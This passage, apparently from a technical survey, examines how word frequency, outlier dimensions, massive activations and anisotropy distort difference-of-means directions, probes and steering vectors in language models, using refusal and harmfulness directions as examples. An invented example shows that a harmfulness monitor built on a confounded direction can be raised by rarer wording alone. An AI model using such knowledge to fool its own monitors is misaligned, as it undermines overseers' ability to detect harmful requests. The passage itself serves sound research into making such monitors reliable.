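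The experiment also connects frequency to anisotropy. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the direction of $\mathbf{b}$ from BERT base's output vectors, the mean cosine among those vectors fell from 0.15 to 0.09, so the frequency direction accounts for part of the anisotropy, at least in the output vectors. In the same model, the activations just before the addition of $\mathbf{b}$ were nearly orthogonal to it, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.08, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. This suggests that much of the frequency adjustment enters after the point where researchers usually read a direction.

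Further training can change the bonus. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bonus's correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and its correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Frequencies from a general corpus may therefore be a poor guide to a model with a lot of specialised training.

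### Outlier dimensions

Many newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen 14B, have no such bias vector. In these four, a few coordinates of the last layer have a similar effect. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied them along with four other models.

Macocco and colleagues gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had it predict the next token. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value over all passages is among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer, which means it is extreme for at least half of all inputs, whatever the text is about. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. They then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other coordinates to zero.

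| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Without them | With only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
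| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions promote common words. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and it predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504. Without those dimensions, it predicted 11,116 different tokens, and the rank correlation between a token's frequency and how often the model predicted it dropped from 0.70 to 0.53.

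The outlier dimensions work like the fixed bonus in GPT-2. They added about 5 to the score of "the" even in passages where Pythia predicted "States", roughly as much as they add to the scores of common words when it predicts those words. Pythia still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates gave it a larger advantage over "the". Pythia does have a bias vector, and 20 of its 39 unusually large entries fall on outlier dimensions, so the two teams have partly found the same mechanism.

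The remaining three models don't fit the pattern. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores of common words, and removing them barely affects accuracy. StableLM loses a lot of accuracy without them, but they don't raise the scores of any particular tokens. Macocco and colleagues conclude that this way of handling frequency is common but not necessary.

Timkey and van Schijndel had found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate a model's predictions. The two results are compatible, because Timkey and van Schijndel studied smaller, older models, zeroed one coordinate at a time, and selected coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity. Still, the difference means that a large coordinate may or may not affect the output, and we can find out only by intervening on it.

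*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a more general description by fitting a single direction in the space of output vectors that represents the overall frequency distribution of tokens. The further the final activation points along this direction, the more the model defaults to predicting common tokens. The direction is spread over many coordinates. Anything that adds to the activations along it, such as a neuron, an attention head or an external steering vector, changes how common the predicted tokens are.

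The shared offset may itself carry this default. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) feeds the average internal state of a small experimental model into its prediction head. The top predictions are commas and words like "and", "the" and "in", and the full distribution has a rank correlation of 0.46 with token frequency in the training data. Adding a separate bias vector that could have produced the same default shortened the average state by only 6%. The architecture is unusual, so standard transformers may behave differently.

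### Massive activations

Some extreme values, called massive activations, appear on only a few tokens. "Activation" here means a single number, not the whole vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as numbers above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median of their layer. In one example from Llama 2 7B, four of roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer qualified, and the largest was about 2,600 against a median of 0.2. In that model, they always appear in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break.

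| | Outlier dimensions | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens | Most tokens | The first token, some punctuation and, in some models, words like "and" and "of" |
| Which layers | Mostly the last | Early layers until shortly before the last |
| Apparent role | In many models, favouring common words in the output | A constant that attracts attention |

Massive activations hardly depend on the input. Sun and colleagues found that setting the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages over other texts did not change accuracy. Later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry these values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the values to a few early layers that strongly amplify any token aligned with a particular direction. The values persist because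 later layers only add to the activation.

Full stops, "and" and "of" are very common, but Sun and colleagues suspect that models place massive values on such tokens because they carry little meaning that a huge constant could overwrite. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about frequency, but it does make punctuation a confound. In Llama 2 7B and its chat version, a text normally contains four massive values if it has a full stop or line break and two if it has neither, so an average over all tokens of a request could reflect its punctuation. Reading only the last token avoids most of this problem, unless that token carries a massive value itself.

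### Frequent words vary more between contexts

Frequency also affects how much a word's activation changes from one sentence to another. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. More frequent words had lower cosine similarity between their two BERT activations, whether or not the word's meaning was the same. This held after controlling for the word's number of meanings, its part of speech and whether it took the same form in both sentences. In the most frequent tenth of the pairs, experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, while a classifier based on cosine similarity labelled 25% that way.

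Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences each of 39,621 words and computed the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's ten activations. The radius grew with log frequency (correlation 0.62). Bernas and colleagues found that frequent tokens vary less, but they measured input vectors, which don't yet reflect context, during training.

Static embeddings showed the opposite bias, with pairs of frequent words coming out as too similar, so a correction designed for one type of vector could make the other worse. The overall effect in BERT is also modest. On a second dataset, adding frequency to a model that predicts human similarity ratings raised explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

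Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, propose a correction based on vector length. They observed that a word's average BERT activation tends to be longer the more frequent the word is. Their version of cosine similarity shrinks both lengths by a factor that depends on the word's frequency $\psi$:

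$$\cos_\alpha(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\alpha(\psi_x)\;\|\mathbf{y}\|\,\alpha(\psi_y)}, \qquad \alpha(\psi) = 1 + m\,(b - \log\psi)$$

They chose $m$ and $b$ to maximize accuracy on the training part of the same sentence pairs, with separate values for function words such as "the". For other words, $m$ is 0.00427 and $b$ is 4.821, which raises the score for two occurrences of a word with a log frequency of 15 by about 9%. On new pairs, the correction raised the share of same-meaning pairs identified from 75% to 84% but lowered precision from 64% to 61%.

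The explanation for the correction is less well supported than its results. Cosine similarity divides by vector length, so longer vectors have lower similarity only if their dot product doesn't grow in proportion. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues assume this without testing it. The correction amounts to a fitted increase in similarity for frequent words, and they tested it on one model and one dataset.

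### Which concepts get a usable direction

Corpus statistics also affect whether a concept has a simple direction at all. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts of the form "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For each of 24 relations, such as a country's capital, they tried to replace the model's computation with a linear map from the activation of the subject $\mathbf{s}$ to that of the object $\mathbf{o}$:

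$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

They estimated $W$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ change $\mathbf{o}$. To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The map's causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

For two sizes of the OLMo model, counts of how often each subject and object had occurred together in the training text were available at up to eight points in training. The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with this count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's. A relation's average score exceeded 0.9 once its subject-object pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Whether a relation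 reached this count early or late in training made little difference.

A model can answer factual questions correctly without representing the facts linearly. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but a linear map for this relation had a causality score of only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data 21 times on average. Failing to find a direction for a rare concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

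The study is correlational, and it covers factual relations, not properties of whole requests. The pattern may not extend to deception and refusal, because they can't be counted as word pairs and a chat model learns much of its refusal behaviour after pretraining. If it does extend to them, kinds of harm that people often write about will have cleaner directions than rare ones, and a direction built from common examples may miss the rarer kinds.

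### What to expect at the last token and in late layers

The activation at the last token reflects both that token and the one the model is about to produce. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compares the activation at the end of a prompt with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. In every model and layer tested, the nearest match was the prompt's own last token, or a close variant of it, more than 20% of the time. If harmful and harmless requests end in different tokens, a difference-of-means direction will partly encode those tokens. Researchers can easily avoid this in chat models by reading the activation at the formatting tokens, which are the same after every request.

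Prompts that end in the same formatting tokens can still differ in the token that comes next. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds that the first layer already rotates activations from representing the current token towards representing the next one. In a late layer, the frequency of the model's next word therefore probably matters more than the frequency of the words in the request. Refusals tend to open with a few stock words such as "I" or "Sorry", while answers open in many different ways. A refusal direction from a late layer should partly encode this difference, and matching the requests for word frequency would not remove it.

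The effect should be strongest in the last layer, since most of the outlier dimensions there are not outliers in earlier layers. It should also vary between models. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer's own network makes the outlier dimensions large, so a direction read after that layer can include them, whereas BERT adds much of its frequency adjustment later, in the prediction head. To check a direction $\mathbf{v}$, a researcher can compute $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and correlate the results with log frequency. If a late-layer direction has a strong correlation, steering with it would make common words more or less likely in any text, even text unrelated to harm.

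## What a difference of averages cancels and what it keeps

Subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another removes the offset that all activations share, but keeps the effect of any difference in word frequency between the two sets.

### Four parts of an activation

Suppose that the activation for a text $t$ is a sum of four parts:

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \mathbf{b} + q(t)\,\mathbf{u} + c(t)\,\mathbf{k} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(t)$$

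Here $\mathbf{b}$ is the shared offset, $q(t)$ is the average log frequency of the text's words, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction along which the model records it. The number $c(t)$ is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, $\mathbf{k}$ is the direction for harmfulness, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(t)$ is everything else. Real activations need not add up this neatly, but the sum is enough to follow what subtraction does. Averaging over the harmful set $H$ and the harmless set $B$ and subtracting gives

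$$\mathbf{d} = (\bar{q}_H - \bar{q}_B)\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{k} + (\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_H - \bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_B)$$

Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's cancels the shared offset and leaves the concept, plus a frequency term proportional to the difference in average word frequency between the two sets. Using more texts reduces only the noise. With 128 texts in each set, as in Arditi and colleagues' training sets, the noise along any axis is an eighth of that in a single activation.

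Topic, length and phrasing would each add a term that behaves like the frequency term. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a single behaviour pointed in different directions, so they must have contained something specific to the prompts. They also steered about equally well, which suggests that these prompt-specific parts did little harm to steering in that experiment.

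Subtracting one average from another cancels the offset part of anisotropy, but only if the offset is the same on both sides. Different final tokens or massive activations on punctuation can make it differ. The other part, uneven variation, remains, so the leftover noise is largest along the directions in which activations vary most.

### Why centring helps a one-sided average

Sometimes there is no natural second set. A researcher who wants a model to write fantasy stories can collect fantasy stories, but almost any other text counts as "not fantasy". The simplest steering vector is then the average activation over the stories, which still contains the whole offset.

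Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average activation over a sample of general training text from each steering vector. They listed the five vocabulary tokens that best matched each vector in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all matched the same five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

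Centring also improved vectors meant to trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and English–French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it did. The link between the size of the offset and the benefit of removing it is therefore still a conjecture.

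For a two-sided contrast, centring does nothing. Subtracting any fixed vector $\mathbf{m}$ from both averages gives

$$(\boldsymbol{\mu}_H - \mathbf{m}) - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_B - \mathbf{m}) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_H - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B$$

Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that methods which subtract an opposite prompt already centre implicitly. This is exactly true for two averages taken at the same place in the model, because subtracting the same mean from both leaves their difference unchanged. Centring a one-sided average subtracts the average over general text, so the result is also a contrast between two averages, and it keeps any difference in word frequency between the stories and general text.

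Measurements on three models that generate both text and images illustrate the identity. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) computed the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of activations at the models' middle layers. They then rescaled every activation to length 1, subtracted the midpoint between the text average and the image average, and measured the similarity again.

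| Model | Two text tokens | Two image tokens | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.75 → 0.17 | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.65 → −0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.45 → 0.18 | 0.17 → −0.16 |
| Liquid | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.42 → −0.08 |

The similarities for mixed pairs turn negative because the midpoint lies between the two groups, which leaves text and images on opposite sides of it. As Zeng and colleagues point out, their steering vectors don't change at all under this centring, since each one is a difference within text or within images. (The rescaling is another matter. It divides each activation by a different number, so it would change a difference vector, and they used it only to compare activations.)

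In UniAR, the average activation for happy images is 53 times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average, separately for images and sentences, cancels this large gap between text and images. The two resulting happy–sad vectors have a cosine of 0.47, far above the ±0.03 expected for random directions, so they partly share an emotion direction. The same cosine is only 0.09 in Emu3.5 and 0.02 in Liquid, so UniAR may be a favourable case.

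### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how large the frequency term can get. Imagine activations with just two axes, one for frequency and one for harmfulness. The frequency coordinate rises by 2 for each unit of log frequency (base 10), and the harmfulness coordinate is 1 higher for harmful texts. The harmful texts use words that are rarer by 0.8 log units on average, or about six times less common. The difference of means is then

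$$\mathbf{d} = (2 \times (-0.8),\; 1.0) = (-1.6,\; 1.0)$$

The difference vector's cosine with the harmfulness axis is $1/\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.53$. A researcher would label this vector "harmfulness", although word frequency accounts for $2.56/3.56$, or 72%, of its squared length. When the vector is used as a monitor, a text's score rises by 1.0 if the text is harmful and by 3.2 for each log unit of word rarity. Replacing the words in a harmless request with ones half as common would raise its score about as much as making the request harmful.

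Matching the two sets for word frequency reduces the gap to 0, so the difference of means becomes $(0, 1.0)$, which has no frequency component. Equal average log frequencies are enough here because the frequency coordinate is linear in log frequency. If the relationship were curved, the two sets would need the same distribution of frequencies.

### Using the spread within each class

If new texts are not available, the existing ones may still contain enough information to separate frequency from harm. Some harmless texts use rare words and some harmful texts use common ones, so frequency varies among texts with the same label. A standard method uses this variation by weighting the difference of means with the inverse of the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, a matrix that records how activations vary among texts with the same label:

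$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\mathbf{d}$$

In the example, this divides each coordinate of $\mathbf{d}$ by its variance within a class. Suppose that log frequency has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and that both axes have additional noise with variance 0.25. The variance is then $2^2 \times 1^2 + 0.25 = 4.25$ along the frequency axis and 0.25 along the harmfulness axis:

$$\mathbf{w} = \left(\frac{-1.6}{4.25},\; \frac{1.0}{0.25}\right) \approx (-0.38,\; 4.0)$$

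The cosine with harmfulness rises to about 0.996. A text would now need words about 200,000 times less common to gain as much from rarity as from being harmful.

The repair depends entirely on how much word frequency varies within classes. If all harmful texts had one word frequency and all harmless texts had another, both axes would have a variance of 0.25. The weighting would then multiply both coordinates by 4 and leave the cosine at 0.53. Rarity and harm would always occur together, so we couldn't determine algebraically which of them the label refers to.

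The example also gives the AUROC each direction would reach, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The last column uses new texts in which word frequency varies as before, but harmful texts don't use rarer words than harmless ones.

| Direction | Cosine with harmfulness | AUROC on its own dataset | AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, frequency matched | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
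| Weighted by inverse covariance | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Either method, no frequency spread within classes | 0.53 | 0.996 | 0.58 |

The direction from the fully confounded dataset scores best on its own texts, because two perfectly reliable cues separate the classes better than one, but it does little better than guessing on new texts. The weighted direction scores slightly higher than the matched one on its own dataset because it still partly uses word rarity, and it loses that advantage when the classes no longer differ in rarity.

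Real activations make the weighting harder. With 128 texts per class and 4,096 coordinates, the texts show no variation at all in most directions, and $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{d}$$

A small $\lambda$ keeps almost the full effect of the covariance, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. The remedy also restores some of the confound. In the example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance, 2.25, lowers the cosine with harmfulness from 0.996 to 0.85. Whitened cosine similarity, which compares directions that researchers have already found, also uses the inverse covariance.

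### Filters and patterns

The weighted direction is built for reading, and the best direction for reading a concept need not be the right one to add. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why for brain recordings. Their simplest example has two sensors. One picks up a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

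$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best filter for reading the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights $(1, -1)$, even though $x_2$ doesn't contain the signal. The pattern, which describes how the recordings change when the signal changes, is $(1, 0)$. If $s$ is harmfulness and $d$ is word frequency, a good probe may subtract out frequency by giving a large weight to a coordinate that records only frequency. Adding the probe's weights to the activations would then change that coordinate too, although harmful and harmless texts do not differ there.

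In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first of two coordinates, but the best linear classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the labels at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second alone. The second coordinate helps because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. For linear classifiers, they recover the pattern by multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data, which in this example turns the filter $(1, 2)$ into the pattern $(1, 0)$.

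That multiplication undoes the inverse-covariance weighting, so the pattern for a two-class problem is the difference of means. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and recommend the difference of means for changing how a model uses a concept. Projecting out the filter removes only what one probe uses, and another linear probe can still recover the concept. According to their analysis, an SAE's encoder works as a filter that detects a feature, and its decoder holds the pattern that writes the feature back.

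Their derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the texts, as it would in a balanced contrast set. A confound breaks this assumption. The difference of means is always the pattern of the label, and in the invented example the label combines harm and rarity. Its pattern, $(-1.6, 1.0)$, would be the wrong vector to add for changing harmfulness alone.

Covariance weighting came much closer to the concept in that example partly because the harmfulness and frequency axes were at right angles. Suppose instead that the dataset is matched for frequency, but the model represents harmfulness along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the frequency axis. With the same spread and noise as before, the difference of means points exactly along harmfulness. The weighted direction is about $(0.14, 3.2)$, and its cosine with harmfulness is only 0.83. It is still the better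 detector, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.71, because it avoids the axis along which word frequency adds so much variation. Weighting can therefore raise the detection score whether it moves the direction closer to the concept, as it did with the confounded dataset, or further away, as it does with this balanced one.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how well directions read a concept with how well they steer it in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They varied $\lambda$ to move gradually from a covariance-weighted direction to the difference of means for truthfulness and sentiment. Stronger steering has more effect whatever the direction, so they compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

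In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading differed from the best direction for steering. Reading worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was at least ten times larger, which gives a direction closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering with the best reading direction changed the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means did.

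The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. But Sadeghi and Becker had estimated the directions on one kind of text and steered on another. When they used the same kind of text for both, the extra effect disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

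Using the difference of means does not guarantee successful steering either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of seven ways to choose a direction that would make answers correct more often, including probe weights and the difference of means. None had a consistent effect on new questions.

### A planted confound

Nobody knows the true concept direction in a real model, so one way to test a correction is to add a confound deliberately. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model include a concept such as fishing or dog training in its answers. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

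They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Their baseline vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. On the skewed set, the vector's score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. The topic therefore accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length, the same share that frequency had in the invented example.

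Their correction uses the other concepts to find out which directions are a nuisance. For each concept $c$, a matrix $S_c$ records how far its activations spread around the common centre. For the target concept $t$, they compute

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{others}}$$

where $\overline{S}_{\text{others}}$ is the average matrix for the other concepts and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise their variation. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are directions along which the target's activations spread widely and those of the other concepts do not. Projecting the baseline vector onto them removes most of what the concepts have in common, including the topic.

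The projected vector scored 0.543 on the skewed set, 88% of its score on the balanced one, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. A version that used topic labels to delete the topic direction scored 0.583, so the projection recovered most of the score that could be recovered, without using labels. However, Xenos and colleagues had defined the topics by clustering activations, so the topics were bound to stand out in activation space. A confound spread over many weak directions could be harder to remove.

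In their larger tests, subtracting the average over all concepts also worked better than an ordinary difference of means, even without the projection. This may seem to contradict the rule that centring adds nothing to a two-sided contrast. But with $C$ concepts,

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\boldsymbol{\mu}_c = \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\left(\boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \overline{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

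so the result is still a two-sided contrast, with the other concepts in place of a single neutral set. The improvement came from a better comparison set, because the offset cancels either way.

The projection is harder to apply to a dataset with only harmful and harmless requests. If both classes vary equally, they also spread equally around their midpoint, and with $r = 1$ the matrix $A_t$ is zero. Adding 5 to 10 concepts improved the AxBench scores markedly over using the neutral set alone, but using 20 brought almost no further gain. To remove word frequency from a harmfulness direction with this projection, a researcher would need several additional sets of texts that differ in word frequency for reasons unrelated to harm.

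## Whitening, removing shared components and comparing directions

Researchers often use the cosine similarity between two safety directions to judge whether the underlying traits are related. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares a persona vector with a refusal direction and an "assistant axis". The persona vector's cosine with refusal is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, and the paper concludes that the persona vector partly opposes refusal. Its cosines with the assistant axis are 0.10 and 0.13, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal. Cosines with random vectors all stay below 0.05, and by that standard the persona vector and the assistant axis would also count as related. The interpretation therefore depends on what cosine unrelated directions should have.

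### What to expect from unrelated directions

If vectors are equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions, their cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this formula for models with 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates. It gives 0.016 to 0.020, and the paper treats any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. (For the smallest of these models, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations.)

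Safety directions are not equally likely to point anywhere, because the noise left in them lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. If the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, the cosine between two unrelated directions of this kind has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\text{SD}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

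With 4,096 equal variances, the standard deviation is again 0.016. If ten components instead share half the variance equally and the rest is spread evenly, the standard deviation is about 0.16, and a cosine of −0.18 would be unremarkable. Directions built from scrambled labels are therefore a better baseline than random vectors.

The centre of the baseline can move as well. Cosines between raw activations include the shared offset. Differences cancel the offset, but two directions measured from the same neutral set both contain that set's average with a minus sign. Let $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ be the averages of two unrelated sets and the neutral set, measured from a common centre. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, then

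$$\cos(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{n},\, \mathbf{b}-\mathbf{n}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}{2\|\mathbf{n}\|^2} = 0.5$$

Two unrelated concepts would therefore score 0.5 just because they share a reference set.

Noise in the estimates lowers the cosine between two steering vectors, so a measured cosine should also be compared with the highest value that noise would allow. Zeng and colleagues computed each steering vector from two random halves of its data and took the cosine between the results. Most of these split-half cosines were at least 0.91, but those of the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations in Emu3.5 and Liquid were between 0.45 and 0.84. Even at 0.45, noise would lower a true cosine of 1 only to about 0.77 with the full data. Noise therefore can't explain why the cosines between the text and image happy–sad vectors were only 0.09 and 0.02 in those two models.

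Interventions provide a check that doesn't depend on a cosine baseline. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate directions in Qwen3-4B for declining to answer because a question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because of safety. The ambiguity direction has a lower cosine with the safety direction than with the knowledge direction. Consistent with the cosines, subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention for lack of knowledge but barely reduced safety refusals. Cosines and intervention results don't always match, however. In the chain-of-thought study, steering had no effect on Qwen-3.5 9B's behaviour, even though its steering vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 across datasets.

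### Emotion vectors in small models

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) had models write ten stories for each of 20 emotions, averaged the middle-layer activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for neutral text. Jeong tried to measure a baseline by taking the mean cosine among the activations of 20 neutral factual sentences.

| Instruction-tuned model | Neutral sentences | Emotion vectors |
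|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.988 | not reported for this method |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | not reported for this method |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 0.357 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.686 | 0.441 |

In Gemma-3, even a raw cosine of 0.98 would therefore be below average. The lower values for emotion vectors in SmolLM2 and Llama-3.2 don't confirm emotion-specific structure, although Jeong takes them as confirmation. The two columns aren't comparable, because the neutral sentences keep the shared offset, whereas subtraction removes it from the emotion vectors. A suitable comparison would average groups of neutral stories and subtract the same neutral average from each. The resulting values would also fall well below the baseline.

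In Jeong's study, opposite emotions did not have a negative cosine in any model. The value for "happy" and "sad" was 0.32 in SmolLM2. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions from positive to negative, partly because *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported negative values in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that study subtracted the average over all emotions, while Jeong subtracted a neutral average. Subtracting the vectors' own average makes them sum to zero, so some of their cosines must be negative, whereas subtracting a shared neutral average tends to produce positive cosines. The difference between the studies may therefore come from the subtraction rather than model size.

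### Whitening

A model's behaviour doesn't fully determine the angles between its activations. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the activations of trained networks by an invertible matrix and built the inverse into the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines changed by 0.13 on average in a small network for reading digits and by 0.05 in an image classifier. The differences that safety papers interpret are often no larger. Fewer such changes are possible in the middle layers of transformers, because each layer normalises activations by their overall size, so stretching the space would change the result. Raw cosines there are not completely arbitrary, but they may not measure similarity of meaning.

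Whitening chooses coordinates in which the data vary equally in every direction. It needs a reference sample of activations with average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The whitened cosine is the ordinary cosine after this step. For two difference vectors, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ cancels, it is

$$\cos_w(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{a}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{b}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{b}}}$$

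The invented example with a frequency axis shows how whitening can help. Suppose a second dataset, for deception, has the same gap in word frequency as the harmfulness dataset, and deception has its own axis. The two differences of means are $(-1.6, 1, 0)$ and $(-1.6, 0, 1)$. Their raw cosine is 0.72, although harmfulness and deception are unrelated here and the datasets share only a skew toward rare words. With a variance of 4.25 along the frequency axis and 0.25 along the others, the whitened cosine is 0.13. If word frequency varied no more than anything else in the reference sample, whitening would leave the cosine at 0.72. Scrambling the labels would not expose the shared skew either.

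Probe weights must be multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, rather than the $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ used for difference vectors, to keep the probe's score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ the same in whitened coordinates. The cosine between two probes then uses $\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and it equals the correlation between their scores on the reference texts. Applying the difference-vector formula to probe weights would exaggerate the directions that whitening is supposed to shrink.

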